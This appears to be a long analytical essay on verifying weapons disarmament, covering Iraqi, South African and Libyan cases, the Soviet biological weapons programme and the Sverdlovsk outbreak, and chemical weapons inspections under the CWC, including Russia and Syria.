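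The inspectors, now under Blix, carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found no stocks of banned weapons. They did find missiles that could fly about 30 km beyond the 150 km limit, and started destroying them. Iraq dug up the remains of most of the 157 biological bombs it said it had destroyed at one site in 1991. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. But most Iraqi scientists at first refused to be interviewed without an official present or a tape recorder running, which made it hard to tell whether they were speaking freely.

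In October 2002, American intelligence told the government that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" (quoted in Pollack, *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*). The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts may have assumed Iraq still had anything it could not prove it had destroyed. It also found signs that the analysts were under unusually strong political pressure.

Under that assumption, even cooperation could look like concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented an intercepted order from one Iraqi officer to another to remove references to "nerve agents". A later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that Powell had misread an attempt to clear away traces of old programmes. The CIA's 2006 review, published by the National Security Archive (2012), criticised analysts for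 not considering events from an Iraqi point of view.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group's staff of about 1,750 visited 1,200 suspected sites and found no stockpiles. Duelfer told the Senate that he did not believe any existed, although he could not answer every question. He also reported that Iraq could have made mustard gas again within months. Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, says that irreversible disarmament requires both verification and something that stops a state from rebuilding its programme. In Iraq, sanctions and inspections largely prevented rebuilding even while verification remained incomplete.

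### South Africa's uranium accounts

South Africa also dismantled its weapons in secret and destroyed most of the designs, but the IAEA came to believe its account. The country had built six simple nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk gave a written order to dismantle them. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and by early September its staff had melted down the highly enriched uranium. It declared the uranium to the IAEA that October but did not say that the material had come from bombs. De Klerk did not disclose the programme publicly until March 1993.

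The inspectors' main task was to find out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had enriched. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they started with the pilot enrichment plant, where the uranium-235 that went in should have equalled the total in the product and the waste.

A small error in the waste figure can make it look as if enough uranium-235 for a bomb is missing. Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of uranium containing 700 kg of uranium-235, and its product contains 270 kg. The remaining 430 kg should be in the 99.7 tonnes of waste, making up 0.43% of it. If inspectors measure 0.40% instead, about 31 kg seems to be missing, more than the IAEA's 25 kg threshold for one weapon.

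South Africa's first balance showed a discrepancy. It shrank considerably after inspectors went through thousands of old operating records, including those from shutdowns, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and found the amount consistent with the declaration. Finally, they checked transfers between the plant's operator and the state arms company, and compared serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks.

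South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in its experimental devices or of how it had dismantled its first device, and by September 1993 inspectors had not resolved a discrepancy at a second enrichment plant. But the bombs' essential material still existed, so inspectors could measure it, whereas Iraq had poured its anthrax into the ground.

The inspectors also had better access to people and sites in South Africa, where officials let them interview the programme's main staff and visit every site they requested, including some that were not on the official list. De Klerk had given a written order and then announced it to the country. Unlike Saddam's officials, South African engineers who answered questions could therefore be sure that they were carrying out government policy.

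South Africa had other advantages, since it was not under threat of invasion and wanted to end its international isolation. But it was not completely open. The government did not disclose its chemical and biological programme in 1993, and American and British diplomats pressed it for a fuller account in 1994.

Researchers disagree on whether apartheid South Africa was an autocracy. White voters could remove the government, but the Black majority could not vote. The Polity index, which scores governments from −10 to 10, put South Africa above zero because the index gives much weight to political competition and limits on the executive. Political scientists who count a state as democratic only if at least half of adult men can vote classify South Africa as a dictatorship until 1994. By either measure it was very different from Saddam's Iraq, so its success in proving that its weapons programme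 had ended is only weak evidence that a personalist regime could do the same.

### Libya's equipment and its hidden shells

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi publicly renounced Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Two months earlier, Western authorities had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American aircraft removed the most sensitive nuclear equipment and the bomb designs in January 2004, and a ship took most of the rest in March. The IAEA verified that the nuclear programme had ended (Kerr 2019, *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*).

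Gaddafi ruled as personally as Saddam, but the United States did not have to rely on his word that the programme had ended, because it held Libya's nuclear equipment. Inspectors could also compare Libya's account with information from its supplier, a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The programme was far from producing a bomb, so Gaddafi had less to give up. He could also expect a reward, and the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004. His bargain looked worse in 2011, when NATO bombed his forces during an uprising. North Korea said that disarmament had left Libya open to attack.

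Libya's chemical declaration was incomplete. In 2004 Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and destroyed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs while OPCW inspectors watched. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported more mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2012 that they were chemical weapons. The undeclared stock was much smaller than the declared one, but Libya could probably have used the shells soonest, because the declared agent was in storage containers.

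OPCW inspectors had been visiting Libya for seven years to check what it had declared, and no other government had requested a challenge inspection to look for more. It is not publicly known whether Gaddafi deliberately kept the undeclared chemical shells or his officials left them off the declaration. Libya still had chemical weapons when the United States lifted sanctions in 2004, a year after invading Iraq, which had no stockpile.

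## Why the biological weapons ban failed to bind the Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives nobody the right to enter sites and take measurements, which inspectors had in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the original text and receive other states' ratifications, yet it was expanding its biological weapons programme as it signed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls this programme by far the largest of its kind. The programme violated the treaty from 1975, when the ban took effect, until at least 1992.

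### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first refused to negotiate on them separately from chemical weapons but agreed to do so in 1971, and the two superpowers negotiated the final text. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that they removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

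Even the British draft had no standing inspectorate. It would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints, mainly about the use of biological weapons. Britain had said in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible. Moscow was still refusing inspectors on its territory, so insisting on them would probably have prevented a treaty. The United States was already destroying its stocks, so it could sign without giving anything up, and it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

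American officials thought biological weapons were useless and so had less reason to worry about cheating, but some Soviet generals and scientists thought the weapons were useful.

### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret edict of that year that gave priority to military uses of modern biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, agriculture and industry, so Biopreparat's institutes could pass for part of a real civilian effort.

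Biopreparat worked alongside facilities of the defence, agriculture and health ministries. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a military testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were standby factories, which would start making weapons only if the leadership expected a major war. Such factories are particularly hard to judge from outside, because they may contain no weapons in peacetime.

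The number of staff is less certain. An unsigned article, *Planning a plague*, gives Biopreparat alone 25,000 employees at 18 or more research sites, and some estimates for the whole Soviet programme reach 65,000. If the higher figure is right, the programme employed more than twice as many people as Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

Raymond Zilinskas thinks that scientists helped cause the expansion. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, used the prospect of new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. He persuaded General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme and had his own reasons to agree. Some defence officials thought, much as Nixon had, that biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons.

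This account is partly a reconstruction, because the Russian government still keeps the programme's records from the early 1970s secret. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg published the standard history in 2012. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, they used Central Committee papers, declassified British and American documents, and interviews with Soviet scientists and managers. Most of those interviewed came from Biopreparat, and even its managers did not know how the leadership had reached its decisions.

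### Who knew

Access to the biological weapons programme required a special clearance that few civilian officials or military officers held. Secrecy was stricter than for nuclear weapons because the programme was about to become illegal. Zilinskas thinks that in 1969–1971 only a few people, even in the General Staff, knew that an expansion was under discussion.

Brezhnev and the Politburo left most military decisions to the defence ministry. A retired general told American interviewers that Brezhnev was "very weak" in this area and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff probably made the main choices about biological weapons. Once officials knew Brezhnev favoured a course of action, they followed it without question.

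Other party leaders could in principle have held Brezhnev to the treaty, but only if they knew he was breaking it. According to Leitenberg, the programme was kept going by a small group of senior scientists, the General Staff directorate in charge of biological weapons, and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. All of them had a professional interest in its survival.

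### The belief that the United States was cheating

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about their time in secret laboratories had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The speakers said the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some considered this crude propaganda, but others may have believed it.

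The United States had tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons programme. It let journalists watch the destruction of its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team to former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, and visitors could not tell from these buildings what scientists might be doing elsewhere.

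American intelligence had also encouraged Soviet suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological work. After November 1969, some messages they sent through a double agent claimed that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by mid-year.

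The false messages may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg testified, based on interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. It may have influenced the anthrax work without causing the whole programme. The papers dated 1986 to 1992 that Leitenberg has seen never mention it.

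Soviet intelligence never located an American programme, and Zilinskas thinks its most senior officers must have known there was none. They may not have told the people below them, and those who wanted a larger Soviet programme had reason to keep others afraid of an American one. Regular inspections in both countries might have made it harder to keep claiming that the American programme existed. Ken Alibek, the first deputy chief of Biopreparat, later said he had believed in it until he visited former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991.

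### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals. Western newspapers reported the outbreak early in 1980. Soviet journals then reported that the disease had spread among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it by eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals. American officials suspected that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military laboratory.

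The official story was hard to refute from abroad. Anthrax had occurred among animals in the region since before the revolution, and livestock had died of it that spring. The city's public health measures also fitted the story. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials burned such meat at roadblocks. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented the official account in the United States. They described 96 patients, 79 of them with the intestinal form of the disease, which comes from eating infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

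Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local doctors said the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from other evidence: a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, the names on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

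The team then mapped where the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. It knew where 66 of them lived and worked. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km from the laboratory.

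Weather records and the movements of five patients indicate that the release happened on Monday 2 April. The five lived and worked outside the affected strip but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, starting that day. The wind blew along the strip for most of the day, but fewer than 2% of readings at the nearby airport for the rest of April showed a wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

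Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason those places would have formed a line downwind from a laboratory. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April.

In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee later doubted that the laboratory was responsible. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The 1994 study could not establish what had gone wrong or what the laboratory had been doing.

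The leak alone did not quite prove a violation, because the BWC allows defensive work and officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine. To show a breach, investigators would have needed to learn the quantities and the purpose from records or from staff who were free to talk. The false story was strong evidence of concealment, but an army might also conceal an accident during permitted work. Inspectors arriving in May 1979 could have examined patients and collected the hospital records before the KGB took them. Instead, outsiders needed more than 13 years to establish the basic facts, and could do so only because the government had fallen.

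### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, made another accusation, that Soviet-backed forces were using fungal toxins against people in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory found toxins in a few samples. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken both the BWC and the 1925 ban on using such weapons.

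Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and attributed them to wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in swarms. British scientists found no toxins in their own samples. UN experts interviewed refugees but could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and in 1982 they reported that they could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations.

The bee explanation accounts well for the spots but does not show what, if anything, made the refugees ill. A few analysts still defend the accusation, which the United States has never withdrawn. Investigators with prompt access to the villages could have tested victims, looked for weapon remains, and compared places that reported attacks with places that did not. This evidence would have gone by the time anyone could visit freely.

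The US government, despite its large intelligence service, apparently mistook bee droppings for a weapon in the yellow rain case. Meselson was probably right about yellow rain, but he gave the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak more credit than it deserved, which shows that even a careful scientist could misjudge a secret programme from abroad.

### Defectors and visits

The United States and Britain got much better evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates his defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. In March 1990 the two governments formally asked Moscow to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as 15 times.

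According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew about the programme, although he repeatedly denied it to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. From November 1986, officials discussed it under the label "Special Problems". They proposed to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else, and apparently did not start destroying them until late 1989. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) published documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up. The military also lied to Gorbachev, so he may not have known how large the programme was.

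Gorbachev had overruled his generals to let in missile inspectors, but he did not do the same for biological weapons. Leitenberg points out that Western pressure came when Gorbachev was weakest, with food running short, several republics demanding independence and hardliners gaining influence. Missile inspections had also not required him to admit wrongdoing, whereas an honest account of the biological programme would have exposed some 15 years of violations and shown that his own denials were false.

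In January 1991 the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes. The experts thought parts of the institutes were too large and too heavily protected for the civilian work their hosts described, but the hosts denied having worked on weapons.

Yeltsin admitted to the programme in early 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin did neither. More scientists defected, and Alibek moved to the United States later that year. In September the United States and Britain got Russia to sign a three-way agreement that promised access to its military biological sites.

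Teams then visited civilian sites in all three countries, and the Russians went to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on how to inspect the military laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for dragging out the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest, and the officers who had advised him to keep the programme were still in their posts.

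Western aid gave foreigners more access to the facilities than the agreement did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert facilities of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian work. The institutes needed the money, and the conversion work regularly brought foreign scientists into them. Leitenberg is satisfied that these sites turned to legitimate research and business. The defence ministry's three main laboratories received no such aid and were still closed to foreigners when he testified in 2014.

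### Why biology is hard to inspect

Soviet secrecy explains only part of the difficulty, because biological laboratories are hard to check in any country. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology affect how easily states can limit it. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons need a separate development process, how armed forces deploy them, and how fast someone could convert a civilian product to military use. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

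These features affect opposite sides of the trade-off between transparency and security. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is in use everywhere, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classified 24 military technologies on this basis, some of them differently in different periods. Examples from each group are:

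| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties, with few problems of checking | Warships: treaties that relied on states' own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: almost no treaties |

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States could tell them apart without inspectors. Military and civilian satellites became harder to distinguish as satellites took on more military and commercial tasks, and three rounds of talks on banning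 anti-satellite weapons failed.

Biological weapons work is hard to tell from civilian work because disease agents are microscopic, many have legitimate uses in medicine and research, and a vaccine plant can switch to making weapons. Inspections are also harder for the host to accept than nuclear ones. Drug, food and farming companies all depend on biotechnology, so an inspector could learn valuable trade secrets in a plant that has nothing to do with weapons, whereas a nuclear inspector learns little about other industries.

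Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of widespread technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The BWC is the one exception, and they say it supports their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since having no treaty and having a weak one both count as evidence for it.

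Vaynman and Volpe's argument has more trouble explaining chemical weapons. Chemical plants are also dual-use and found throughout the economy, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology in the narrow-use group because the weapons had a limited military role, but they describe biological weapons in much the same way. So the technology makes a biological inspectorate difficult but probably doesn't rule one out.

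### The failed protocol

The exposure of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes gave the BWC's members a strong reason to add legally binding checks, and in 1994 they agreed to negotiate a protocol that would do so. By spring 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a small inspectorate would visit some of them at random, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

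The United States rejected the draft verification protocol in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat but would endanger trade secrets and work on defences against biological attack. The same inspections can have both faults, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict. But some disputes had little to do with inspection. Daley mentions disagreements over export controls. Several developing countries wanted an end to restrictions on the sale of biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that critics feared would narrow the ban.

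Such a protocol would have made cheating riskier, but it might not have exposed Biopreparat or deterred the Soviet leadership. Moscow would probably have declared the institutes as civilian laboratories, and visitors might have left suspicious but without proof, as they did in January 1991. Still, regular visits from 1975 onwards would have forced the organisers to keep up the pretence at dozens of sites, and the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have given other members grounds to demand an investigation.

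### Russia and the talks today

In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that the US government still questioned in official reports whether Russia was complying. From 2021 the State Department said in its annual compliance reports that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme and was violating the treaty. Russia denies this, and its officials now also say that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, which contradicts Yeltsin's admission.

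The public evidence that Russia still has a biological weapons program is thin. Vladimir Putin wrote in 2012 that Russia should develop weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and Leitenberg found no later clarification. In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of extensive new construction at a military biological site near Moscow. Some of the buildings looked like high-security laboratories, which a country also needs to study dangerous diseases or develop vaccines. The State Department may have better evidence from U.S. intelligence agencies, but other governments cannot check it.

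The BWC's members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it could not agree even on new mechanisms for reviewing scientific developments and helping members with peaceful biology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the treaty faces "a defining test". Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants new measures to cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materials as well.

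In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Software could plausibly search trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and disease reports for patterns that people miss. It could also compare purchases with civilian needs, as UN inspectors did in Iraq, but on a much larger scale.

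But the inspectors in Iraq could then visit the sites and demand an explanation. If a program flagged an unusual purchase or a new building in Russia, governments would be in roughly the same position as in 1980, when they knew that people in Sverdlovsk had died of anthrax but could not go there to find out why.

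## How chemical weapons were declared, destroyed and held back

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first worldwide ban on chemical weapons, had no inspectors. It forbids using poison gas and germs in war, but not making or storing them. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate if an enemy used gas first.

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928. From December 1935 its aircraft bombed and sprayed Ethiopian soldiers and villagers with mustard agent, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. The League of Nations had already imposed trade sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it never extended them to oil, and it lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won. Iraq, a party since 1931, used mustard agent and later nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. UN experts examined the wounded and the bomb fragments, and in March 1986 the Security Council publicly held Iraqi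 forces responsible. It imposed no sanctions, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted Iran to win the war.

Italy's and Iraq's violations both became public while they were still going on, so better detection would have changed little. Both countries were dictatorships, but they were also attacking enemies that could not respond with chemical weapons. Nazi Germany had large stocks of nerve agent and did not use them on the battlefield, probably in part because it expected the Allies to retaliate with gas.

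### How inspectors check a stockpile

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1997 bans even possessing chemical weapons, so inspectors can look for violations before anyone uses them. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare how much of each agent it holds, where the stocks are, and which plants have made chemical weapons since 1946. Inspectors from the OPCW then visit each store and compare the contents with the declaration. They count shells and containers, take samples from some, and attach numbered tags or seals so they can later check whether every container has reached the destruction plant intact.

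Inspectors stay at the destruction plant around the clock while it runs. They check each delivery against the inventory, follow the work through cameras and instruments, and test what comes out to confirm that it can't be turned back into a weapon. The treaty forbids the cheap methods that armies once used, such as dumping shells at sea or burning them in open pits. States had ten years from 1997 to finish, with a possible extension to April 2012.

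The OPCW also inspects civilian industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The treaty sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard agent and other substances with almost no civilian use. A state may keep no more than a tonne of these in total, for research, medicine and defence. Schedule 2 covers substances with some civilian use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a choking gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

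According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds between April 1997 and June 2014. By then, its inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The OPCW's 2027 budget provides for 241 industry inspections, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. At that rate, visiting 5,000 sites once each would take about 20 years, though inspectors go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

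### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspectors go only to places that a state has declared. A challenge inspection can go anywhere else, and the accused government has no right to refuse it. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let them inside within 108 hours. While at the edge, inspectors can check departing vehicles. Under rules known as managed access, the host may cover equipment and lock away papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

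The United States and the Soviet Union had almost reversed their positions on these inspections, as they did over missile factories. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty with inspections at any time and in any place. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections. Western officials then began to worry about their own military and commercial secrets, and negotiators settled on managed access as a compromise.

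No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not ask inspectors to look. Governments seldom explain why, but several reasons are plausible. An accuser has to name a site, and this may show the violator which of its secrets have leaked. The violator could drive shells away in four and a half days, though it might not be able to remove every chemical trace. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they cleared it, and it may respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sites. Publishing an accusation carries fewer of these risks.

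A challenge inspection would have added little in Syria, although Syria seemed to offer the best occasion to use one. Special decisions in 2013 had already given inspectors a right to visit suspected sites there, and with a challenge inspection they would still have needed to know where to look. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers a request over the attack on Douma in April 2018, when a Syrian helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building and killed about 43 people.

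### Russia's 40,000 tonnes

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents at seven sites, the largest stock in the world. It was short of money and missed its first target, to destroy 1% of the stock by April 2000. It began destroying the agents in December 2002 at Gorny, in the Saratov region, in a plant that Germany helped build. The United States spent about $1 billion on another plant, at Shchuchye. Congress had first held up the money for several years, partly because it doubted that Russia's declaration was complete.

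Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, more than five years after the final deadline, and the OPCW verified the destruction. The UK government's *Statement to the 28th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2023) records that by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared.

Russia has destroyed more chemical weapons under inspection than any other authoritarian state. But it gave up fairly little by complying, because the weapons were old and dangerous to store, Russia had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and foreign governments paid part of the cost. The work also continued from Boris Yeltsin's presidency into the increasingly personal rule of Vladimir Putin, so it is weak evidence about which kind of government complies.

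### The nerve agents that Russia did not declare

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents now known as Novichoks. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, helped expose the programme in 1992, and the Russian authorities arrested him. Russia has never declared any Novichok. The CWC's schedules did not list these agents until 2020, but the treaty bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

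In March 2018 someone smeared a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, had spied for Britain. He and his daughter Yulia nearly died. British government scientists identified the agent. OPCW inspectors then collected their own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the British result and found the agent very pure. That summer a local man found a perfume bottle containing the same agent, and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying it on herself.

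The laboratories could identify the agent but not who had made it. They could not tell whether the agent in the bottle and the agent on the door handle came from the same batch, because moisture had altered the residue on the handle. The case against Russia also rests on police work. British detectives used security camera footage and travel records to trace the movements of two Russian intelligence officers, and found traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. In December 2025 a British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death, as the UK government (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council. Russia denies this, and its officials have suggested several other culprits, including Britain.

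The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia in August 2020, and his family had him flown to Berlin. A German military laboratory found a Novichok in his samples, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed this. The OPCW took its own samples, and its laboratories found an agent that resembled the Novichoks on the treaty's new list but was not on it. Russia said its doctors had found no poison and invited OPCW inspectors to visit. The visit did not take place because of the conditions Russia set, according to the Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

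Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Britain, Sweden and other European governments have since concluded that someone there poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The British government argues that only Russia had the means, motive and opportunity. That argument is persuasive because he was in a Russian prison, but outsiders have to trust these governments' laboratories more than they did in 2020, when the OPCW itself collected samples from Navalny.

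These poisonings do not show that Russia has kept a military stockpile. An assassin needs only a few grams, which one laboratory can make and a traveller can carry in a perfume bottle. The inspectors at Russia's destruction plants could have done their work perfectly and seen no sign of such a small amount.

### Gas on the Ukrainian front

The main charge against Russia in Ukraine is that it has used tear gas in combat. The CWC lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, and soldiers who cannot identify a gas may answer with something deadlier.

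Russian state media themselves reported Russia's use of riot control agents in May 2023, according to the British government. In 2024 the OPCW confirmed riot control agents in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front (UK government, *Statement to the 29th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). By October 2025 the OPCW had issued three such reports, and Ukraine had counted more than 10,000 violations since 2022 (UK government, *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). The United States also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

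In November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation that blamed Russian forces for using riot control agents. Britain said OPCW staff had confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations groundless and said Ukraine was the one using chloropicrin and riot control agents, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. A laboratory can show that a grenade contained tear gas but not who dropped it, and the OPCW has not formally named a culprit. Still, the samples and Russian media reports together support the tear gas charge well, while the public evidence on chloropicrin is thinner.

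### Syria joins under threat

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, who had inherited a highly personal dictatorship from his father, denied responsibility. In September he brought Syria into the CWC to ward off American air strikes (AP, 2026), under an arrangement that his ally Russia had negotiated with the United States.

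Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients for nerve agents, and some 1,230 empty munitions. The civil war made it too dangerous to destroy the chemicals in Syria, so Danish and Norwegian ships took most of them out through the port of Latakia by June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States destroyed others. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all the chemicals removed from the country and all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

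Syrian forces resumed chemical attacks before the last shipment left. From April 2014 their helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine, which is used to treat water and isn't listed in the convention's schedules. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* points out that a government can still turn to industrial chemicals after inspectors take away its sarin and mustard agent. In 2017 Syrian aircraft also dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, so Syria must have either hidden some of its old programme or made new agent.

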